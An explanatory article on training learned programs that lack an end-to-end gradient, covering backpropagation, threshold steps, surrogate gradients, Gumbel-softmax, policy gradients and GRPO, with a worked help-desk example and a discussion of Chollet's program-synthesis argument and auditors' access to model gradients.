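# Training Learned Programs That Cannot Be Differentiated, and Overseeing Them Without Gradients

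## Gradients, backpropagation and the program steps that break them

In machine learning, engineers write the general form of a program, and an automatic procedure fills in a large set of numbers, called parameters, from examples. In a neural network, the most common program of this kind, the parameters are mostly weights, which are multipliers in long chains of simple arithmetic. A large network has billions of parameters. Training means finding values for them that make the program do its job.

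Almost every large network in use today was trained by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. This works only if the error changes smoothly with the parameters. Ordinary software rarely behaves that way, because it takes one branch or another, looks up entries in tables and calls other programs. Developers now build neural networks into such software. The resulting learned program can be globally non-differentiable, meaning that its final result has no useful derivative with respect to all of its parameters, even if some of its parts have one. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, predicted in *The future of deep learning* (2017) that models would develop in this direction. Training such a program requires another method, and the people who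 must inspect and correct it can't use gradients through the whole program either.

### How a network learns from its gradient

Training needs a number that measures how well the program did. It either lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the output was, or raises a reward, which measures how good the output was. Putting a minus sign in front of either one turns it into the other.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter w is the slope of the loss at the current value of w. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) gives the standard definition: the change in the loss caused by a small change δ in w, divided by δ, in the limit as δ shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each parameter.

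A network with two parameters can illustrate backpropagation. It computes a score s = w·x + b from an input x. With x = 2, w = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.7. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6 per unit of s. The score changes at a rate of 2 per unit of w, because x is 2, and at a rate of 1 per unit of b. Multiplying these rates along each path gives the gradient, which is −1.2 for w and −0.6 for b. Both numbers are negative, so a small increase in either parameter lowers the loss. The training procedure then moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its derivative, by a twentieth of the derivative's size, so w becomes 0.36 and b becomes 0.13. The score rises to 0.85 and the loss falls to 0.0225. Training a large network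 repeats this kind of step many times.

The backward pass used the −0.6 in this example for both parameters. This reuse keeps the amount of computation low. The backward pass calculates the sensitivity of the loss to each intermediate number once, then uses it for everything further upstream. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, states the exact result. If a program computes its output in T elementary operations, a procedure exists that computes both the output and the whole gradient in at most C × T operations. C depends only on the list of permitted elementary operations, not on the number of parameters.

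*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says that computing the full gradient by backpropagation often takes four to five times as much computation as one evaluation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives an upper limit of six times and a typical figure of two to three. Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the program takes n + 1 runs for n parameters and yields only an approximation. For a network with a billion parameters, that is about a billion runs, compared with the equivalent of about five for backpropagation. Backpropagation does need more memory, because it has to store intermediate values from the forward run for use in the backward pass.

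Gasnikov and colleagues make the comparison in terms of information. Running the program to get its loss yields one number, while the backward pass yields one number per parameter for a small multiple of the same computation. A training method without the gradient therefore gets much less information from a given amount of computation.

### A help-desk program with a threshold

Consider a program that answers customers' messages for a software company. A neural network reads each message and gives it an urgency score s between 0 and 1. A branch then selects a table of urgent replies if s is at least a threshold θ, and a table of routine replies otherwise. A lookup routine picks the reply from that table that fits the message's topic. The program's parameters are the network's weights and θ.

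Suppose the company tests the program on ten messages. The five urgent messages score 0.41, 0.62, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.96, and the five routine ones score 0.08, 0.17, 0.29, 0.48 and 0.55. The loss is the share of messages that get a reply from the wrong table.

| θ | Wrong replies | Loss | Change in loss if θ rises by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
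| 0.60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The program makes three times as many mistakes with θ at 0.45 as at 0.60, yet the derivative is zero in every row. Changing θ by 0.001 has an effect only if it moves θ past one of the ten scores, which happens about one time in a hundred from a random starting point.

When a small change in θ does change a reply, the loss jumps. The customer whose message scored 0.62 gets the urgent reply at θ = 0.620 but a link to the help pages at θ = 0.621. This nudge of 0.001 raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.2, a slope of 100. Halving the nudge doubles the slope, which grows without limit as the nudge shrinks, so the derivative at θ = 0.620 does not exist.

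Backpropagation multiplies the sensitivities along each path from the loss to the network's weights. Every such path runs through the comparison with θ, where the sensitivity is zero, so every weight in the network gets a derivative of zero too, even though the network itself is smooth. A parameter already at its best value also has a derivative of zero, so an engineer cannot tell from the derivative alone whether training has finished or never began.

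### Which steps do the damage

Some steps can be used in gradient training even though their slope is undefined at certain points. For example, many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is undefined at zero, but it is 1 for positive inputs, which is enough to learn from. Gasnikov and colleagues report a proof that stochastic gradient training still converges when it uses the slope values that standard software returns at such points.

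Loops and branches do not by themselves prevent differentiation either. The software records the arithmetic that the program carried out and differentiates that, whichever path the program took. Baydin and colleagues describe the method as "blind" to control flow that does not directly alter numbers. Mike Innes similarly writes in Flux's *What Is Differentiable Programming?* that a program with loops, branches and recursion has a gradient as long as its building blocks do.

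A branch breaks the gradient at the choice of which side to run. Blondel and Roulet write an if-else statement as π·v₁ + (1 − π)·v₀, where v₁ and v₀ are the results of the two branches and π is 1 or 0. Sensitivity flows only to the branch that ran. None flows through π, because π comes from a hard threshold, which is flat on both sides of its jump. If the help-desk program had a second network writing its urgent replies, that network could still learn from the messages that reached it, but θ would not change. If no parameter influences the choice, most differentiation software handles the branch without difficulty, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025).

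Sampling a word also involves a threshold. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one. Suppose it gives "reset" 0.70 and "refund" 0.30, and the program picks "reset" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.70. Raising the probability of "reset" to 0.71 changes nothing if the random number is 0.55, but if it is 0.705, the word changes from "refund" to "reset", and perhaps everything the model writes after it changes too. Always taking the most likely word does not help, because that choice also changes only in jumps.

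Table lookups and sorting break gradients for much the same reason. A table has a row 17 and a row 18 but nothing in between, so the output has no slope with respect to the row number. Backpropagation can still adjust the contents of a row, as it does in language models, which begin by looking up a list of trainable numbers for each word. Sorting likewise passes gradients through to the values it rearranges, but the order itself changes in jumps.

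Integer arithmetic does not allow the infinitely small changes that define a gradient. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, and the smallest possible change is one whole unit. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) built a small language model with 8-bit integer weights and trained it from scratch by scoring randomly altered copies. It reached a lower test loss than a conventional network of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on equally large batches of data. The largest run took around 180 times as much processor time as the conventional one.

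A call to outside software, such as a web search or a commercial simulator, returns an answer without the record of arithmetic that backpropagation needs. Gasnikov and colleagues note that backpropagation is then inapplicable in principle, and that the returned value is usually inexact too. Training can get past some of these obstacles with a surrogate gradient, a made-up derivative that replaces one that is zero or undefined.

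### Three meanings of "no gradient"

People say "no gradient" when a system was trained without gradients, when the finished system has no gradient, or when an overseer isn't allowed to see the gradients. These three situations have little to do with one another.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama language models with up to eight billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle without using gradients. At each step they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to all the parameters of each copy, scored the copies' answers, and shifted the model's parameters towards the noise that had scored well. One Qwen model with three billion parameters improved from 10.0% to 60.5% correct. Blondel and Roulet hold that search without derivatives suits problems of fewer than about ten dimensions, but this result shows that the limit does not apply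 to every problem. Because the models had already gone through ordinary training, the result does not show that search can replace backpropagation from the start. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained by the same kind of search with models trained by reinforcement learning.

Search did not change the design of the Qwen and Llama models. They are transformers, like most current language models, and a transformer consists of smooth operations regardless of how its weights were found. Anyone who has the weights can therefore backpropagate through the finished model to get a gradient for further training or inspection.

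In other cases the finished system has no gradient, however its parts were made. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that join language models to web search, code interpreters and other tools, and describes them as built from non-differentiable components. The language models in these systems were usually trained by backpropagation and are each still differentiable, but the full chain from the user's question to the final answer is not. *Optimas* (2025) adds that running the entire system to get a single score takes a lot of computation, and any method that learns from scores alone needs many of them.

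Other overseers lack gradients because the developer doesn't give them access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an outside evaluator can send the model queries and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. White-box access covers everything, including gradients. Evaluators often get only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) found the same for audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Unlike the derivative of a hard threshold at its jump, these gradients exist. The developer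 can compute them at any time and could share them with evaluators under a contract or through a secure interface.

The term "black box" also has different meanings in different fields. Gasnikov and colleagues use it as optimisation theory does, for any routine whose inner workings the method has no access to, and such a routine may return a gradient along with each value. In the literature on audits, black-box access does not include gradients.

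All three situations can occur in one product. Suppose the help-desk company trains its scoring network by backpropagation on labelled messages, sets θ by trying twenty values and keeping the best, and sells the program to a bank, whose auditor may only send in messages and read the replies. The company used no gradient to set θ, and the finished program has none for θ. The scoring network does have a gradient, which the company could share at any time. The auditor cannot tell from the replies whether a gradient doesn't exist or is being withheld.

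## Why future learned programs might have no end-to-end gradient

François Chollet's prediction that models will come to resemble ordinary software rests on an argument that he first made in his May 2017 essay on the Keras blog. He called the essay "completely speculative", and he expanded the argument in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. It has four steps:

1. A neural network fits a continuous curve to its training data, so it copes only with inputs that resemble that data.
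2. Exact, reusable procedures need the discrete structure of a program.
3. A model built from such program steps is not differentiable as a whole.
4. Developers must therefore find such models by search, and use gradient descent only for the differentiable parts.

Much of Chollet's argument for the first step is now out of date. His forecast has held up better, because language-model agents already have no end-to-end gradient, though developers did not reach them by the route he described.

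### From fitted curves to programs

Chollet gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training data contained no sofas. He calls the ability to handle inputs close to the training examples "local generalization". He argues that people can generalize much further because they reason from abstractions. A network might need millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can use physics to plan the launch and succeed in one or a few attempts.

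Chollet uses sorting as an example of an exact procedure. A network needs a massive amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained on even more data to sort ten. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. Chollet attributes this difference to the fact that networks relate things by similarity, while programs capture structure that is exactly the same across cases. Two examples can be enough to reveal such a structure.

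Chollet then imagines a network that can use programming steps as well as smooth layers. Recurrent neural networks already repeat one smooth operation in a loop that a human wrote. In the models he expects, training would determine where to put loops and branches, when to create a variable or write to disk, and whether to store information in a list, a graph or a hash table. The whole program would have no end-to-end gradient, though its individual modules would still have gradients.

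The 2017 essay lists four existing ways to train such a model: genetic algorithms, evolution strategies, some forms of reinforcement learning, and ADMM, which splits a large optimisation problem into linked smaller ones. In the book, Chollet emphasises discrete program search, combined with gradient descent for the smooth modules. Because the number of possible programs grows too fast to try them all, he wants a neural network to learn from millions of earlier searches and suggest where to look. He also expects AI systems to share a library of subroutines, so that they need to solve each problem only once.

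### Problems that were not in the training data

In the book, Chollet calls a language model "helpless" when it meets something with no direct equivalent in its training data. He created a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI to test how well a system handles such unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes with every puzzle. Chollet writes that between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up base language models, which answer without extended reasoning, about 50,000-fold, but the models' scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%.

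Models that reason before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024 at a cost of about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. The foundation Chollet set up to run the ARC contests then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored only in the low double digits at reasonable cost. AI systems can now solve most of that set too. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

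The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra on these games and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 99.9%, and it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

These results contradict the claim that language models are helpless on new problems, and the book's claim that they cannot recombine what they know into new programs while working on a task. The games provide many cases of language models adapting on the fly to truly novel tasks. Before GPT-5 came out, Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a "critical mass" of such cases would change his mind about language models.

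Another example comes from mathematics. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial functions that had been open since 1939. In IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Olivia Buzek of IBM attributes this to the model trying more possibilities than people had, while a colleague, Ambhi Ganesan, stresses the skill of the person steering it. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the model did more than retrieve a memorised answer.

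The new scores weaken the rest of Chollet's argument less, because the systems that achieved them do more than evaluate a fixed curve once. At its maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% when the surrounding software carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. At medium effort the gap was wider, 38.6% against 98.4%. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and devised its own shorthand for planning moves. So program-like structure did help, but a language model produced it while playing.

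A much smaller network gives Chollet's first step some support. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the original public evaluation puzzles but only about 17% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the kind of drop one would expect from local generalization. The same project is less encouraging for search. The researchers had set out to train a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search, and had built the transformer only to supply candidate answers, but the guided search worked less well than they had hoped.

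### Whether a network can learn an exact procedure

Chollet says language models add numbers with about 70% accuracy unless they hand the sum to a program. He doesn't name the models or say how long the numbers were, so the figure is hard to check, and we can't assume it holds for the models of late 2026. The more important question is whether gradient descent can produce an exact procedure at all.

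Some recent work suggests that smooth training can come close to producing discrete structure. According to Envisioning's *Symbolic approximation*, Tom McCoy and colleagues at Princeton wrote equations over symbols that reproduce the behaviour of trained networks, including small networks that manipulate lists and large language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and ordinary language. The equations matched the networks so closely that one could replace the other. If this holds widely, smooth training can create discrete structure without anyone building it in. Chollet could reply that he predicts a close match, since his complaint about addition is that networks get it nearly right.

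The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long advocated combining neural networks with symbolic programs, reports evidence for Chollet's side in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers at Tufts University tested robot-control models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. With three blocks, the best purely neural model succeeded 34% of the time, while a system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time and used far less energy. The combined system also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version it had not seen before, which the purely neural models could not complete. Because the test covered robot-control models, it provides little evidence about what the strongest language models can do. It does show that a planner can extend a procedure to a larger case when a network fails to.

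A language model does not need a perfect adding procedure in its weights, because it can write a line of Python and run it. A program does exact calculations more reliably and with less compute, so the second step of the argument is sound as engineering advice. But it does not imply that training has to build the program into the model.

### Making program steps smooth

Differentiable programming, the practice of writing whole programs so that software can compute their gradients, offers a direct rebuttal to the third step. In the Flux essay, Mike Innes notes that researchers have built differentiable versions of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and of a programming-language interpreter. Engineers can also differentiate physics simulators and ray tracers, the programs that compute how light produces an image. So a system can look much like a program and still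 have a gradient.

The help-desk program, for example, chooses the urgent table whenever a message's score s reaches the threshold θ. It can instead give the urgent table a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−(s − θ)/0.05)) and the routine table the rest. With θ at 0.60, the urgent table gets a weight of 0.60 for a message that scores 0.62. Raising θ to 0.61 lowers that weight to 0.55. The loss is now a weighted average over the two tables, so it changes smoothly with θ, and backpropagation can adjust θ.

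But the customer can receive only one reply, so the company has to restore the hard choice when it deploys the program. Training also has to compute both replies. This takes little extra compute for one choice, but if each choice determines what happens next, twenty two-way choices produce about a million paths. Some steps cannot be smoothed at all. A program has to either delete a file or keep it, and a company cannot smooth a search engine that it does not control.

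Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, try to keep the benefits of both approaches. Their network invents its own vocabulary of program symbols, and a second, differentiable network runs programs written in it. According to Paper Notes, the system first guesses a program for a new task, then improves it by gradient descent. Bonnet works at Ndea, which Chollet co-founded to pursue program search.

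Chollet accepts part of this rebuttal. He writes in the book that the two kinds of abstraction are "more of a spectrum". A continuous curve can represent a discrete program if it has enough parameters, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. Discrete programs can also represent smooth calculations, which computers carry out using only ones and zeros. But he maintains that each kind suits different problems. For example, someone who tried to recognise handwritten digits in Python without machine learning might write thousands of lines and reach 90% accuracy.

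With this concession, the third step of the argument becomes the claim that developers could make many program steps smooth, but will often need fewer resources to leave them discrete and do without the gradient.

### Ndea and symbolic descent

Chollet now has a company, Ndea, working on the fourth step. He announced it in January 2025 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. They described its focus as "deep learning-guided program synthesis" (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, 2025). A few months earlier, Knoop and Chollet (2024) had made the case for this combination in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, arguing that deep learning alone would not win the ARC contest. On its home page, Ndea called deep learning and program synthesis "equally important" and compared the state of program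 synthesis in 2025 to that of deep learning in about 2012. The company has a team of 15, according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*.

Ndea's public description of its work became more ambitious in 2026. On April 3, it posted a statement by Chollet that the company was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using what it calls "Symbolic Descent". This goes further than the book, where Chollet describes program synthesis as a complement to deep learning, not a replacement. Deep learning is still part of the plan, though. In February, Ndea had advertised for someone with experience in deep learning and reinforcement learning to help guide its program search.

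The post does not explain how symbolic descent works. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the interview that the post was promoting, the aim is to find the shortest symbolic model that accounts for the data, on the reasoning that a short explanation is more likely to hold for new cases than a long one. The method would do for such models what gradient descent does for networks. According to the same summary, Chollet put the odds of success at around 10% to 15%. Symbolic descent is still unproven, so it is not evidence that program search will replace backpropagation.

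### Agents already lack an end-to-end gradient

While Ndea works on that bet, developers have built systems that are not differentiable end to end by putting language models inside conventional software. A language-model agent, for example, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and feeds the results back to it.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The language model writes a command, sampling one word at a time. Ordinary code checks the command and either runs it or refuses. The result is added to the model's input for the next round. After perhaps fifty rounds, the project's tests either pass or fail.

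The agent's result depends on the model's weights through sampled words, branches and outside programs. Backpropagation cannot pass through these steps, although each call to the model still has a gradient. The agent fits Chollet's 2017 description of a model that is "globally non-differentiable" but has differentiable parts.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a prominent example of a system with no end-to-end gradient. After its source code leaked, Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, drew attention to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, nested up to twelve levels deep. Marcus believes that this symbolic code, more than scale, explains why the product works so well. The number of branches cannot establish that, since the language model may still account for most of the agent's performance.

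Chollet expected training to discover the loops and branches with little or no human involvement, but developers of agents write the main loop as conventional software and train the language model separately, first by backpropagation on text. As it works, the model writes further programs as text, which do not become part of its own structure. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which was on Chollet's 2017 list, because a coding agent can receive a reward whenever its code passes a test. They make little use of the discrete program search that he favours in the book.

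Rewards can guide training here because an agent's long-run success rate has a derivative with respect to the weights, even though the result of a single run does not. Suppose the agent fixes a certain bug in 40% of its runs. A tiny change to the weights slightly alters the probability of each word, which might raise the success rate to 40.01%. Developers have to estimate the derivative from many scored runs.

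## Estimating a gradient through discrete steps: surrogates and reinforcement learning

An engineer whose program is not learning should first find the step where the gradient stops. One way is to compute the derivatives on a batch of examples and follow them backwards from the loss until they are all exactly zero. In the help-desk program, this happens where the urgency score s is compared with the threshold θ.

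The engineer's options depend on what follows the non-differentiable step. If everything after it is differentiable, a surrogate gradient at that step can let backpropagation continue through it. If the program later calls a web search or a test suite, the surrogate is not enough, because backpropagation also stops at that call. The engineer can instead have the network sample its choices from probabilities it computes, and raise the probability of choices that score well. Both approaches still use backpropagation inside the network, so they are usually worth trying before a search method that learns from scores alone.

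### Smoothing the threshold

In the smooth version of the help-desk program, the urgent table's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−(s − θ)/τ)), where τ is the temperature, set to 0.05 in the earlier example. A higher temperature makes the switch between tables more gradual. The smooth loss is the average weight on the wrong table across the ten test messages.

With θ at 0.45, the hard program sends three wrong replies, and the derivative of that count is zero. The smooth loss at a temperature of 0.05 is 0.23 and has a slope of −0.25, so gradient descent raises θ. The slope stays negative until θ reaches 0.59, where the hard program sends one wrong reply, the fewest possible at any threshold.

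| Temperature τ | θ with the lowest smooth loss | Smooth loss there | Hard loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.590 | 0.180 | 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.522 | 0.301 | 0.2 |

At a temperature of 0.20, lowering the smooth loss can make the hard program worse. If training starts with θ at 0.60, gradient descent lowers θ to 0.522, and the smooth loss falls from 0.305 to 0.301. But the hard program now sends two wrong replies instead of one, because the routine message that scored 0.55 gets an urgent reply. At this temperature, even messages that score far from θ noticeably affect the gradient. The urgent message at 0.41 pushes θ down, although θ would have to fall by almost 0.2 before that customer got the right reply.

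A trainer can catch this by running the hard program on held-out messages at regular intervals and plotting its loss next to the smooth program's. If the smooth loss falls while the hard loss rises, training on the surrogate is making the hard program worse. Weights close to one half are another warning sign. With θ at 0.522, the urgent table gets a weight of only 0.53 for the message that scored 0.55, so the smooth program is averaging two replies when the customer will get only one.

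Lowering the temperature makes the two versions more alike, but the original problem returns. At a temperature of 0.002, the slope is about −0.000015 at θ = 0.45, but about −12.5 when θ exactly equals a routine message's score. Engineers therefore often start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, which they call annealing.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice when the program runs and changes only the backward pass. Backpropagation treats the threshold as if its output equalled its input, so it uses a slope of 1 instead of 0. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

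In the help-desk program, let π be 1 if the urgent table supplies the reply and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the message really is urgent and 0 otherwise. The squared error (π − y)² is 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a right one, so its average is the same loss as before. Now only wrong replies have a nonzero slope, and its size is always 2. With θ at 0.45, one urgent message gets a routine reply, which pushes θ down, and two routine messages get urgent replies, which push θ up. The surrogate derivative is (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2, so θ rises.

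Once θ passes 0.48, one mistake of each kind remains. Their slopes cancel, so training stops with two wrong replies, although a threshold just above 0.55 would leave only one. Starting at 0.60, training makes the result worse. The only slope comes from the urgent message at 0.41, so θ falls until the reply to the message at 0.55 is wrong as well. Each wrong reply's slope, taken alone, points in the right direction, but the estimator ignores how far θ would have to move to correct that reply.

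The result also depends on how the engineer writes the loss. Writing it as 1 − π for urgent messages and π for routine ones gives the same loss values, but the surrogate derivative is then zero at every θ, because the terms from five messages always cancel the terms from the other five.

Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through estimator "clearly" biased, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true gradient. They note that it has the right sign for a single layer of hard units, but not necessarily for more layers. It still did best in their experiment, where a network that recognised handwritten digits learned which of its units to switch on for each image. Its test error was 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased estimator. In *MuProp* (2015), an unbiased method did significantly better than straight-through on some other tasks.

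The estimator is still used for rounding. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek rounds many of its model's weights to four bits during the later stages of training, then passes the gradient straight back to a full-precision copy. Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so ignoring it when computing the gradient is a reasonable approximation. The approximation is much less accurate for the help-desk threshold, which turns both 0.62 and 0.96 into 1.

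### Gumbel-softmax

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) covers random choices among many options, such as a language model's choice of words. In the earlier example, a model gives "reset" a probability of 0.70 and "refund" 0.30. The method takes the logarithm of each probability (−0.36 and −1.20) and adds to each a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve named after Emil Gumbel. Picking the word with the larger total samples exactly from the model's probabilities, so over many draws "reset" is chosen 70% of the time.

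Only the added numbers are now random, and they do not depend on the weights. The only step without a slope is picking the larger total. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax, which divides each total by the temperature, raises e to the result, and scales the answers to add up to 1. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are about −0.16 and −0.30. At a temperature of 1, the output is a blend of 54% "reset" and 46% "refund". At 0.1 it is 81% and 19%, and at 0.01 it is almost entirely "reset".

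A later layer of a network can work with a blend of two words, but a search engine needs actual words. The straight-through version of the method, which *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes, therefore sends the winning word forward and uses the blend only for the backward pass. The backward pass still multiplies by the derivative of whatever comes after the choice, so the method does not help with a query to an outside search engine, which provides no derivative.

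As with the sigmoid, the temperature trades one error for another. The gradient is correct on average for the blended program but biased for the hard one, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains. A low temperature reduces this bias but makes the estimates vary widely from one draw to the next. A temperature of 0.5 kept both errors low in the experiments in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, but that value does not work for every problem. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) had to stop lowering the temperature at a fixed minimum because the gradients otherwise diverged, and even then had to cap occasional extreme values that would have ruined the run.

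### A learned programming language with a differentiable interpreter

Macfarlane and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax to train a system that invents its own programming language. One network, the inductor, reads a few input-output examples of a task and writes a short program, choosing each symbol from a vocabulary of 512. During training, each choice is a blend of symbols, and the temperature falls from 8 to 0.5. A second network, the interpreter, starts from the input and applies one symbol at a time. It uses the same weights at every step, so a longer program just runs for more steps. A small penalty on the number of different symbols encourages the inductor to reuse them.

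On a new task, the system makes 1,024 or more randomly altered copies of the inductor's first guess and improves each one with 100 steps of gradient descent, leaving both networks' weights unchanged. The gradient passes through the interpreter and shows how to change each program to fit the examples better.

Gradient search greatly improved accuracy. In one test, the system trained on shifting a sequence to the left by one to five places, then had to shift sequences by six to ten. Its first guesses were never right. Sampling many guesses from the inductor gave 10% accuracy, and gradient search gave 99%. The programs were readable. The system used symbol 231 to shift by one place and symbol 476 to shift by two, and wrote a shift of eight as four 231s and two 476s. In another test, it trained on single operations and then had to combine them. It reached 91%, while the best of the other methods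 reached 29%.

The system depends on careful smoothing. Removing the Gumbel noise from the interpreter cut average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 97% to 5%. Lowering the temperature over 1,000 training steps instead of the usual 20,000 resulted in zero accuracy even on familiar shifts, though 10,000 steps were enough. The researchers also keep the final program slightly blended, because converting it to hard symbols could change its output.

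These experiments used short sequences and lists of integers. No operation in the learned language can take a number as an argument, so the language cannot express "shift by k". The search also takes a lot of computation. The results show that gradient descent can find a program made of reusable discrete parts, but the language was designed without branches, which are one of the main steps that break gradients.

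### The policy gradient

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In reinforcement learning for a language model, the network is the policy and the actions are the words it writes, including its commands to tools. The probability p(a) of an action a depends on a weight w. If R(a) is the reward for that action, the expected reward is the sum of p(a)·R(a) over all actions.

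Changing w changes the probabilities, but not the reward for a given action. The derivative of the expected reward is therefore the sum of R(a)·dp(a)/dw. This is hard to use directly, because it includes every action that the program could have taken. The log-probability identity solves the problem. The derivative of log p(a) is dp(a)/dw divided by p(a), so

dp(a)/dw = p(a) · d log p(a)/dw.

Substituting this into the sum gives

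d(expected reward)/dw = sum of p(a) · R(a) · d log p(a)/dw.

Each term is now multiplied by its action's probability, so the sum is an average over the actions the program takes. A trainer estimates this average by running the program, multiplying each reward by the derivative of that action's log-probability, and averaging the results. This estimate is called the policy gradient.

Suppose the help-desk program can either look up the customer's account or search the manual. It looks up the account with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and p is currently 0.3. For one message, the account lookup solves the problem and earns a reward of 1, while the manual search earns 0. The expected reward is therefore 0.3, and its true derivative with respect to w is p(1 − p) = 0.21.

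The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.7 for the account lookup and −p = −0.3 for the manual search. A run with the account lookup therefore gives an estimate of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, and a run with the manual search gives 0 × −0.3 = 0. Neither estimate is close to the true gradient of 0.21, but their probability-weighted average equals it: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.21.

The trainer can make the estimates vary less by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. With a baseline of 0.3, the two estimates become 0.49 and 0.09. Their average is still 0.21, but their variance, the average squared distance from the true value, falls by about two thirds. Bengio and colleagues prove for binary choices that the estimate is unbiased and that a constant baseline does not change its average.

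The calculation uses the reward only as a number, so the reward can come from a formula, a test suite or a customer. The calculation also doesn't depend on how the agent's tools work. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the model's words and of the tools' responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the tools have a derivative of zero with respect to w, because changing w does not change how a tool responds to a given command.

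The terms for the model's words do need a derivative, which backpropagation computes through the network. The policy gradient therefore works for any program in which a differentiable network makes the choices, even if nothing around the network is differentiable. Evolution strategies don't need even this derivative, because they add the randomness to the parameters instead of the actions.

### GRPO

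DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method called PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. GRPO avoids the second network by sampling a group of G answers to the same prompt and comparing them with one another. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, answer i gets an advantage of

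A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

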